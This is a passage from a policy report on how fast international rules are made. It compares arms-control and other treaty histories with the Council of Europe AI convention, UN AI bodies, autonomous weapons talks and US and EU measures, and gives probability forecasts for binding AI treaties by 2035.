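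Low ratification thresholds are the weakest of the factors that speed adaptation. They must help at the margin, since a treaty that needs three ratifications doesn't have to wait for a fortieth. But the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on liability needed fewer ratifications than its parent, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, and took about twice as long to enter into force. Demand for the rules seems to matter more than the number of ratifications required.

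A draft helps only when governments already accept roughly what is in it. The chairman of the biological weapons talks had a complete text in 2001, and the IAEA already had safety standards in 1986, but neither became a binding treaty at the time.

Negotiators have met about as many deadlines as they have missed. They met their target dates for the Montreal Protocol, the mercury convention and Basel III, and missed them for the liability supplement, the Pandemic Agreement and its annex. Deadlines probably both push governments towards a result and reflect how much they want one.

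Ready-made procedures can matter as much as ready-made texts. Just Security's *Crisis as Catalyst* (2025) describes how Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on the 1956 Suez invasion. The Council then used a 1950 procedure to send the matter to an emergency session of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force a week after the invasion began.

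### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives. Many fail to explode on landing and can still kill civilians years later. Israel fired large numbers of them into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. That November, the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, refused to start negotiating a ban. Norway invited willing governments to negotiate one elsewhere.

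In Oslo on 23 February 2007, 46 states committed to finishing a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, name four ways this process differed from the UN talks: the states agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. Delegates in Dublin adopted the text on 30 May 2008, 15 months after the Oslo mandate, compared with a median of 3.5 years for the binding cases in this survey. The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010.

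The delegates in Dublin never needed to vote on the final text. The rule allowing a vote probably still helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. But agreeing on the goal first may have helped more, because it kept determined opponents away from the negotiations.

The United States, Russia and China have large stocks of cluster munitions and did not sign the convention banning them. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapon since 2022, Ukraine partly with American supplies, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. Wan and colleagues reply that 111 states have joined a ban that none had accepted before, and that using the weapon now damages a state's reputation. The convention's members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, but the armies most likely to use cluster munitions still have them.

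The big military powers took part in the rival UN talks, which by 2011 had produced a draft that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states, most of them supporters of the Oslo treaty, rejected it as a step backwards, and the talks ended. The quick Oslo treaty therefore made it harder to get a weaker treaty with wider membership. Whether that was a loss depends on how many of their older munitions the big powers would have given up.

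### Signed but not ratified

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features of arms control treaties explain why states sign them and then fail to ratify. Using a database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University, it compared the share of signatories that had not ratified with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of rules on compliance and disputes, and whether the agreement had two parties or many. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with that share. If anything, the share was slightly smaller where verification was stricter.

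Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics is probably the obstacle to ratification. As they acknowledge, their statistics cannot show this, because finding no effect of treaty design doesn't identify another cause. They rely on earlier research and on cases such as the United States, where ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Their sample of 128 could also miss moderate effects, and they measured the share of signatories that never ratified, not how long the others took.

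Domestic procedure can speed or block a state's acceptance of international rules. Brazil left its investment treaties of the 1990s unratified while Japan brought all of its own into force, although the texts were broadly similar. Domestic procedure also let the United States join the mercury convention within a month, and made Germany reject health regulations that it supported. Drafters can do little about this except avoid obligations that need new legislation, which also means asking less of states.

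### Starting, finishing and the price of speed

Talks tend to start when a government that can bring others along decides it wants rules. The UN cyber experts agreed on their first report after the United States dropped its opposition in 2009. Other countries joined the first Basel accord after American and British regulators threatened to go ahead alone, and the three NAFTA governments acted once investors had sued all of them. A shock can change a government's mind, as Chernobyl did, but so can an election, a lawsuit or a competitor's plan. Lechner and Wüthrich also found that countries with similar earlier agreements were more likely to open trade talks.

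How quickly negotiators finish a treaty depends largely on what they are willing to leave out. The test ban treaty took ten days to negotiate once underground tests were excluded. Just Security praises the WHO's members for postponing the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, which got the text adopted sooner, though states still cannot sign it.

States often drop verification. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements have no oversight, and that states concluded no new agreements with independent verification in the 2000s. The cluster munitions convention relies on members' own reports.

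Rules made quickly can also bind states without their consent. Resolution 1373 bound every UN member within 17 days of the 11 September attacks, without defining terrorism. Just Security cites the human rights abuses of the following years as one reason to distrust lessons drawn in a crisis.

The 2010 Basel package is the main exception. It was both quick and demanding, partly because regulators left each country to write the rules into its own law. The 2017 revision later stalled at that step.

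## International rules for AI so far

States have agreed on one treaty that regulates AI in general, and it is not in force. They have also signed several declarations, set up a UN scientific panel and spent twelve years in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons. The rules that constrain AI companies come from the EU and national governments, which can act without waiting for other countries to agree.

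### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, began studying a legal framework for AI in September 2019. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that an advisory committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020, and that a new committee had a mandate to negotiate one from the start of 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it negotiating guidelines in November 2022, because the EU was still writing its own AI law, and serious bargaining began only in spring 2023 (Hoxtell, 2025). The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature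 on 5 September.

The negotiation took 2.4 years from the mandate, about a year less than the median for the binding cases in earlier sections. Much of that time was spent waiting for the EU.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A city that uses AI to decide welfare claims, for example, would have to assess the risks, keep enough records for a rejected applicant to challenge the decision, and provide a way to complain. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no technical limits or penalties, and each party chooses its own measures.

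These duties apply in full only to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must address the risks but can decide how, and must declare its choice. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its own AI law. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet in use.

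The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain, pressed for flexibility in how the treaty would apply to private companies. Congress had passed no general AI law, and American negotiators did not want to make commitments before it did. The Commission accepted this because its own law would bind companies in Europe anyway, and it wanted more countries to join. Campaign groups such as Access Now warned that the treaty would become a declaration of principles. Hoxtell also expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect, though he thinks its general wording will help it adapt to new technology. For the most powerful models, the exemption for companies matters most, because private companies develop nearly all of them.

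Twenty states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but China has not. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification in late October 2026, so online claims that the convention took effect in November 2025 are wrong.

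Under Article 30, the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three must come from other members, fifteen of which have signed. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027, 2.9 years after its adoption. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took 2.6 years.

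### The UN's panel and dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

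The panel said that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Any treaty on training powerful models would therefore depend on those two countries, much as the biological weapons protocol depended on the United States.

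The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This may protect the panel's credibility, but governments will have to turn its findings into proposals themselves. In the mercury case, six years passed between UNEP's finding of worldwide harm and its mandate for a treaty.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments did not negotiate the wording of this document, which came from the co-chairs. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits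 reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that.

### Summits, declarations and rival clubs

Non-binding principles for AI existed before ChatGPT. The OECD adopted a set in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, followed in 2021 with a recommendation that covers all its members. After ChatGPT, governments focused on the most powerful models.

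Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, and no outside body enforces the promise.

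Safety then became less prominent. The declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 concentrated on inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. This wider support is weak evidence of progress, because the countries were agreeing to less on safety.

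The G7 took about five months in 2023 to write a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process. In May 2026 its ministers updated the system for reporting on the code, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts at Évian that June. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies joined the leaders there for a working lunch.

The United States and China are building separate groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and wants to base in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding arrangement with 24 signatories on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Neither group is designed to limit what AI developers may build. Tanner and colleagues see the two groups as signs of a widening divide.

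Direct contact between the United States and China has been narrower. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American officials regard it as a main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. This dispute gives each side a reason to guard its models more closely, which would make mutual inspection harder to negotiate.

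### Autonomous weapons

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that failed to ban cluster munitions, began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014. Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", on autonomous weapons (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than seventy did. *Killerroboter* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper WOZ, says that in September 2026 delegates agreed on which weapons to regulate,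 namely those that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

That definition leaves out some military uses of AI. According to WOZ, the US military used AI to help select about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. One was a girls' school in Minab, where, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 168 people died. The military has not published its investigation. If people approved the targets the software suggested, an instrument on autonomous weapons would not cover the strike on the school.

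On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. The Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime in 2019, but this resolution left the matter to the talks in Geneva, where the five opponents could use the consensus rule to block an agreement.

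Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed taking a year longer, with fifteen days of negotiation in both 2027 and 2028.

The review conference met from 16 to 21 November. Russia held up the opening because it wanted to stop observers such as the EU from speaking, so delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors. On the first evening, Reto Wollenmann, a Swiss official, suggested a compromise to start work now and decide later whether the result should be legally binding. The final decision follows that idea. According to Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Delegates avoided the word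 "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

The Swiss foreign ministry called the November decision a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The decision should count as a mandate because the earlier tables count UNCITRAL's 2017 instruction to consider investment reform, which was just as loose. It came 12.5 years after the talks began, and the legal force of the text it calls for is undecided. The United States still wants voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing law is enough.

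Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the forum if it stays blocked, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban did. Their decision probably depends on the next two years of talks.

### Rules that need no treaty

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and legislators were still working on the text when ChatGPT arrived. They added duties for general-purpose models, including safety tests for the most powerful, and adopted the law in June 2024. Because a law was already under way, the EU had binding rules for a new kind of product about eighteen months after the product appeared. Parties to the Montreal Protocol also moved faster by using a procedure they already had.

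Applying the EU's AI Act has been slower. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models that August. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to December 2027. The transparency rules took effect on time. The EU's delay to the Basel trading rules came after an international standard had stalled, but the AI Act delay did not.

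The United States acted even faster. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

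The withdrawal lasted 19 days, less time than it took governments to commission the Chernobyl conventions. A government can act this quickly on companies within its reach when it already has the legal power. But other countries had no say in a decision that affected their users, and an export control does not limit what the United States itself may build. Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, called the episode an embargo that damaged the government's hopes of exporting American AI. Customers abroad now have a reason to look for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off, many of them Chinese.

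### The laboratories' own proposals

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

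Such an agreement needs a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so laboratories would agree not to go below a set figure. Perplexity is appealing because a single number is easy to compare and because better prediction has tended to come with greater ability.

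Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A laboratory could keep its model's perplexity above the floor and still make it much better at writing software or running experiments.

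Banking regulators had a similar problem with banks' own risk models, which they took more than six years to limit. The problem would be harder with AI laboratories, because supervisors could inspect the banks, but nobody yet has that authority over AI developers in every relevant country. A voluntary agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Even so, Kaplan objects mainly to the measure used, so the two companies may be closer on the idea of limits than on how to measure them.

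### Dates for the AI instruments

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the natural shock to measure from for instruments that governments began afterwards. The Council of Europe and the EU had already started work by then, and the weapons talks began even earlier, so the table lists no single shock for those three. The European and American measures are domestic law, so their entry-into-force dates are not comparable with those of treaties.

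| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No single event | Jan 2022 | 17 May 2024 | Not yet; only the EU has ratified | EU through its AI Act |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons | No single event; talks since May 2014 | 21 Nov 2026, legal form undecided | None | Not yet | Not yet |
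| Bletchley Declaration | 30 Nov 2022 | Jun 2023 (summit announced) | 1 Nov 2023 | Non-binding | No specific duties to apply |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 Nov 2022 | May 2023 | 30 Oct 2023 | Non-binding | Voluntary reporting since Feb 2025 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 30 Nov 2022 | Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 | Non-binding | First report and session Jul 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 30 Nov 2022 | Jul 2025 (proposal) | Jul 2026 | Unclear | Being set up |
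| EU AI Act | No single event | Apr 2021 (proposal) | 13 Jun 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | Partial; high-risk rules due Dec 2027 |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Not public | None needed | 12 Jun 2026 | 12 Jun 2026 | Models restored 1 Jul 2026 |

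## Forecasting when binding international AI rules could arrive

People who forecast "binding international AI rules" often have very different rules in mind. Three outcomes are worth separating:

1. Any treaty on AI is in force.
2. A treaty on AI is in force and both the United States and China are parties, whatever it covers.
3. A treaty in force limits how the United States and China train the most advanced ("frontier") models, and each side can check that the other complies.

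Here "treaty" includes an executive agreement that an American president can make without Senate approval. Rough probability estimates for the end of 2035 are over 90 per cent for the first outcome, about one in three for the second and about one in seven for the third. The last two estimates depend heavily on guesses.

### The first outcome

The Council of Europe's AI convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from the fifteen Council members among its twenty signatory states. If each of the twenty has a 10 per cent chance of ratifying in any year, independently of the others, the convention has about an 89 per cent chance of being in force by the end of 2030. At 5 per cent a year, the chance is 41 per cent by then and 94 per cent by the end of 2035.

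The record so far favours the lower rate. If the signatories have had eighteen months each on average, the chance that none would have ratified is about 4 per cent at the higher rate and 21 per cent at the lower one. But governments usually need a year or two to prepare a ratification bill, so a slow start is normal. A probability of about 60 per cent that the convention enters into force by 2030 seems fair. The convention leaves each party to decide how to deal with private AI companies, so a forecaster could infer little about the other two outcomes from its entry into force.

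### Guest's forecast of 2023

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the third outcome would take. Guest considered an agreement that would include the United States and China and regulate training runs, the computations that produce a model. The forecast begins at what Guest called a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable.

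Guest took the average negotiating time in five reference classes and gave each class a weight according to how relevant it seemed.

| Reference class | Period timed | Mean, years | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | Formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
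| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Those of the above that a great power proposed and that concern security | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | | 4.5 |

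Guest then shortened the 4.5 years to four, mainly because frightened governments should negotiate faster than usual. The 90 per cent interval runs from two to eight years.

The inspection agreements contribute more to the average than any other class, but they are the least comparable. Their delay is measured from when a country joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force, while the delays for the other four classes end at signature. Without the inspection agreements, the average is 2.66 divided by the remaining weight of 0.8, or about 3.3 years. The fifth class is also a subset of the fourth, so half of the total weight falls on overlapping cases. Dropping the fifth class as well gives 3.4 years, so the overlap hardly affects the average.

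A more serious problem is that all five averages come from agreements that governments did conclude. Guest looked hard for data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose, found none, and was over 90 per cent confident that nobody had published any. The estimate of whether talks would begin therefore rests on judgment. Guest gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree among themselves on what to ask of China, and a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would then follow, which makes the overall chance of serious talks about 40 per cent. Both estimates assume that the moment of concern has arrived and that advocates are pushing hard for an agreement.

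The forecast also leaves out the time it takes governments to become concerned enough to negotiate. Guest thought the step from concern to talks would take only months. In the historical cases, governments took a median of 9.7 years to get from a shock to a mandate, but much of that time passed before they were concerned enough. Someone asking in 2026 when a treaty will arrive would have to add that wait to Guest's four years.

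### How the forecast reads now

Whether the moment of concern has come is debatable. In September 2026 heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical measures. Legislators in Washington and London had already introduced bills to ban AI that far exceeds human ability (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

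The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have gone less far. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (President Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence"). Both sides said its purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant at the time to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI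 (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

None of this amounts to a mandate. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that such a dialogue is not a negotiation and that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was not a formal agreement. But the incident channel could be the start of binding rules. The Chernobyl conventions also began with a duty to report accidents, one of the easiest duties for rivals to accept.

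If the moment came in September 2026, Guest's interval would put a signed agreement between September 2028 and September 2034, with a middle date of September 2030. These dates apply only in the 40 per cent of cases where serious talks begin. If the moment came with the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the middle date is November 2027, which now looks too early because there are still no talks. It seems more likely that the public and many legislators are alarmed but the American president is not yet persuaded. Guest thought strong concern in one of the two countries might be enough, because its government could offer the other something in return. Even by that standard, the moment has probably not come yet.

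### A forecast in steps

A forecast for the second and third outcomes has to include the wait. One simple way is to treat shocks as events that arrive at random at a steady average rate. Some of them lead to talks, some of the talks succeed, and a treaty counts only if there is time left to negotiate it and bring it into force. The chance of a treaty within T years is then

P = 1 − e^(−r × a × b × (T − D))

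Here r is the number of shocks a year, a is the chance that a shock leads to talks, b is the chance that the talks succeed, and D is the time from the shock to entry into force. If D is longer than T, the chance is zero.

| Input | Any treaty with the US and China | Verified limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks per year (r) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1) |
| Chance that a shock leads to talks (a) | 25% (10 to 50) | 20% (5 to 40) |
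| Chance that talks succeed (b) | 60% (40 to 80) | 40% (20 to 70) |
| Shock to mandate | 6 months | 1 year |
| Mandate to agreed text | 18 months | 3 years |
| Text to entry into force | 1 year | 1 year |
| Total time (D) | 3 years (1.5 to 5) | 5 years (2.5 to 8) |

These are judgments, but each has some support. The rate of one shock every two years comes from counting ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the alarm of autumn 2026 as two shocks in four years. Neither led to treaty talks between the two countries, so the chance that a shock leads to talks can't be very high. The top of the range for training limits is Guest's 40 per cent.

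The closest precedents for judging the chance of success are talks in which military rivals would have had to accept inspection. The Baruch plan and the biological weapons protocol failed, and the 1963 test ban succeeded only after negotiators dropped the part that needed inspectors. But the START treaty of 1991 succeeded, and it let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites. Given this record, a 40 per cent chance of success is perhaps a little high. The forecast allows three years for negotiation, which is close to the historical median, and half that for the narrower treaty, because governments have finished modest or partial agreements much faster.

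The model uses a one-year wait for a mandate, compared with 9.7 years historically, but it represents longer waits as a series of shocks that do not lead to a mandate. Counting from a shock, its inputs for training limits imply a median wait of nearly six years. That is still shorter than the historical wait, even though the historical cases include only problems that governments eventually chose to discuss, so the inputs lean towards optimism.

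For verified limits on training, one shock in five leads to talks and two talks in five succeed, so 8 per cent of shocks end in a treaty. With a shock every two years, one that ends in a treaty comes every 25 years on average. The treaty takes five years from the shock to enter into force, so for it to be in force by the end of 2035, about nine years away, the shock has to come within the next four years. The chance of that is 15 per cent. The same calculation gives 36 per cent for any treaty with both countries.

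The next table shows how the chance of binding international AI rules by the end of 2035 changes when one input at a time moves from the low end of its range to the high end.

| Input changed | Any treaty with the US and China | Verified limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15% |
| Shocks per year | 16% to 59% | 6% to 27% |
| Chance that a shock leads to talks | 16% to 59% | 4% to 27% |
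| Chance that talks succeed | 26% to 45% | 8% to 24% |
| Total time, longest to shortest | 26% to 43% | 4% to 23% |
| All four together | 3% to 95% | Under 1% to 84% |

The last row shows why the central figures are only rough guides. The ranges are wide enough that a pessimist and an optimist could both stay within them and still disagree about most of the forecast.

The chances before 2031 are much lower, at about 7 per cent for any treaty with both countries and zero for training limits, because such limits take five years in the model and only four remain. With the shortest times in the table, the chance of training limits becomes 6 per cent. These estimates also exclude the possibility that the alarm of autumn 2026 will still lead to a treaty. If it is as likely to do so as any other shock, the chances by 2035 rise to 46 per cent for any treaty with both countries and 22 per cent for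 training limits.

The weakest assumption is that shocks arrive at a steady rate. AI systems are becoming more capable, so serious incidents may become more frequent. These incidents may also become more frightening, which would raise the chance of talks, or each government may conclude from them that it must not fall behind.

### What forecasting platforms show

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has asked several versions of the question of when binding international AI rules could arrive, and small differences in wording change the forecasts a lot.

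| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | 9% | June 2026 |
| Will the US and China "be party to" an AI treaty that "controls or monitors AI development"? | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 | July 2025 |
| The same question a month later | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | August 2025 |
| Will such a treaty be "signed by the US and China"? | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | August 2025 |
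| Will the United States sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031? | 5% | October 2025 |

The first of these comes from a question list on Metaculus. The July figures come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the August ones from its *Forecasting AI Futures*, and the last from its *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021).

In August 2025, forecasters put the chance that both countries would be parties at about five-eighths of the chance that both would sign, for both 2030 and 2035. They evidently expected ratification to fail or drag on in a large share of cases, which fits the history of American treaties. For example, START II, a follow-up to the 1991 treaty, never entered into force.

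A treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development is a stricter condition than the second outcome but a looser one than the third, because monitoring alone would satisfy it. The platform's 25 to 30 per cent for 2035 lies between the staged model's 36 per cent for the second outcome and 15 per cent for the third, about where it should be. This is weak support for the model at best, because only 22 people had answered the August question about being party to a treaty, and the 2025 forecasts came before the latest dialogue between the two governments. The 9 per cent for 2029 is higher than any probability the model gives for training limits that early, but the 2029 forecast is for an "agreement", which could be a political deal that needs no ratification or inspectors.

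Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

AI systems now offer another source of forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But a staged forecast depends on conditional questions, such as how likely talks are if a serious incident occurs, and it is still unsettled whether AI forecasters can handle these.

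### Reasons for a faster agreement

Binding AI rules need few parties, because two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers and a handful of companies build the leading models. If those two governments wanted a deal, they could reach one without waiting for 190 others. Hostile governments can still take a long time to agree, as with the START treaty, which took nine years of intermittent talks.

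Drafts also exist, which helped after Chernobyl. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written by people who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It would work roughly as follows:

- Parties ban any training run above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about twenty times the first limit.
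- Developers report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance to a new international agency, which can monitor or pause them.
- Within 120 days of entry into force, each party moves every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- A 15-member council, with a seat for each permanent member of the UN Security Council but no veto, can order a surprise inspection by majority vote.

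Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could not quickly train a forbidden model. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

But governments are far from agreeing with most of this draft. No American president has come close to accepting a limit that would outlaw the models American companies already sell. Negotiators could still borrow the draft's chip definitions or reporting rules for a milder treaty.

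AI itself might make binding agreements easier to reach. The main proposal comes from *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI. Governments will increasingly act through AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the article proposes building these agents to follow instructions except those that would breach a particular treaty. A military logistics agent, for example, would refuse to arrange a prohibited shipment. Each side could then trust the other's agents without watching everything they did. This addresses one of the main obstacles to AI agreements, which is that monitoring thorough enough to be convincing may also expose secrets.

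Somebody still has to verify which agents a government is running, because a state that wanted to cheat could use an ordinary agent or a person instead. The mechanism is also better suited to rules on how governments use AI than to limits on training, because a training violation happens before the new system is ready to follow any rules.

The article does not consider the use of AI to negotiate and draft treaties. AI would probably save less time than people expect, because talks mostly stall over what governments want and rarely over wording. If AI halved the three-year negotiation, the chance of verified training limits by 2035 would rise from 15 to 20 per cent. Doubling the chance that a shock leads to talks would raise it to 27 per cent.

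### Reasons for a slower one

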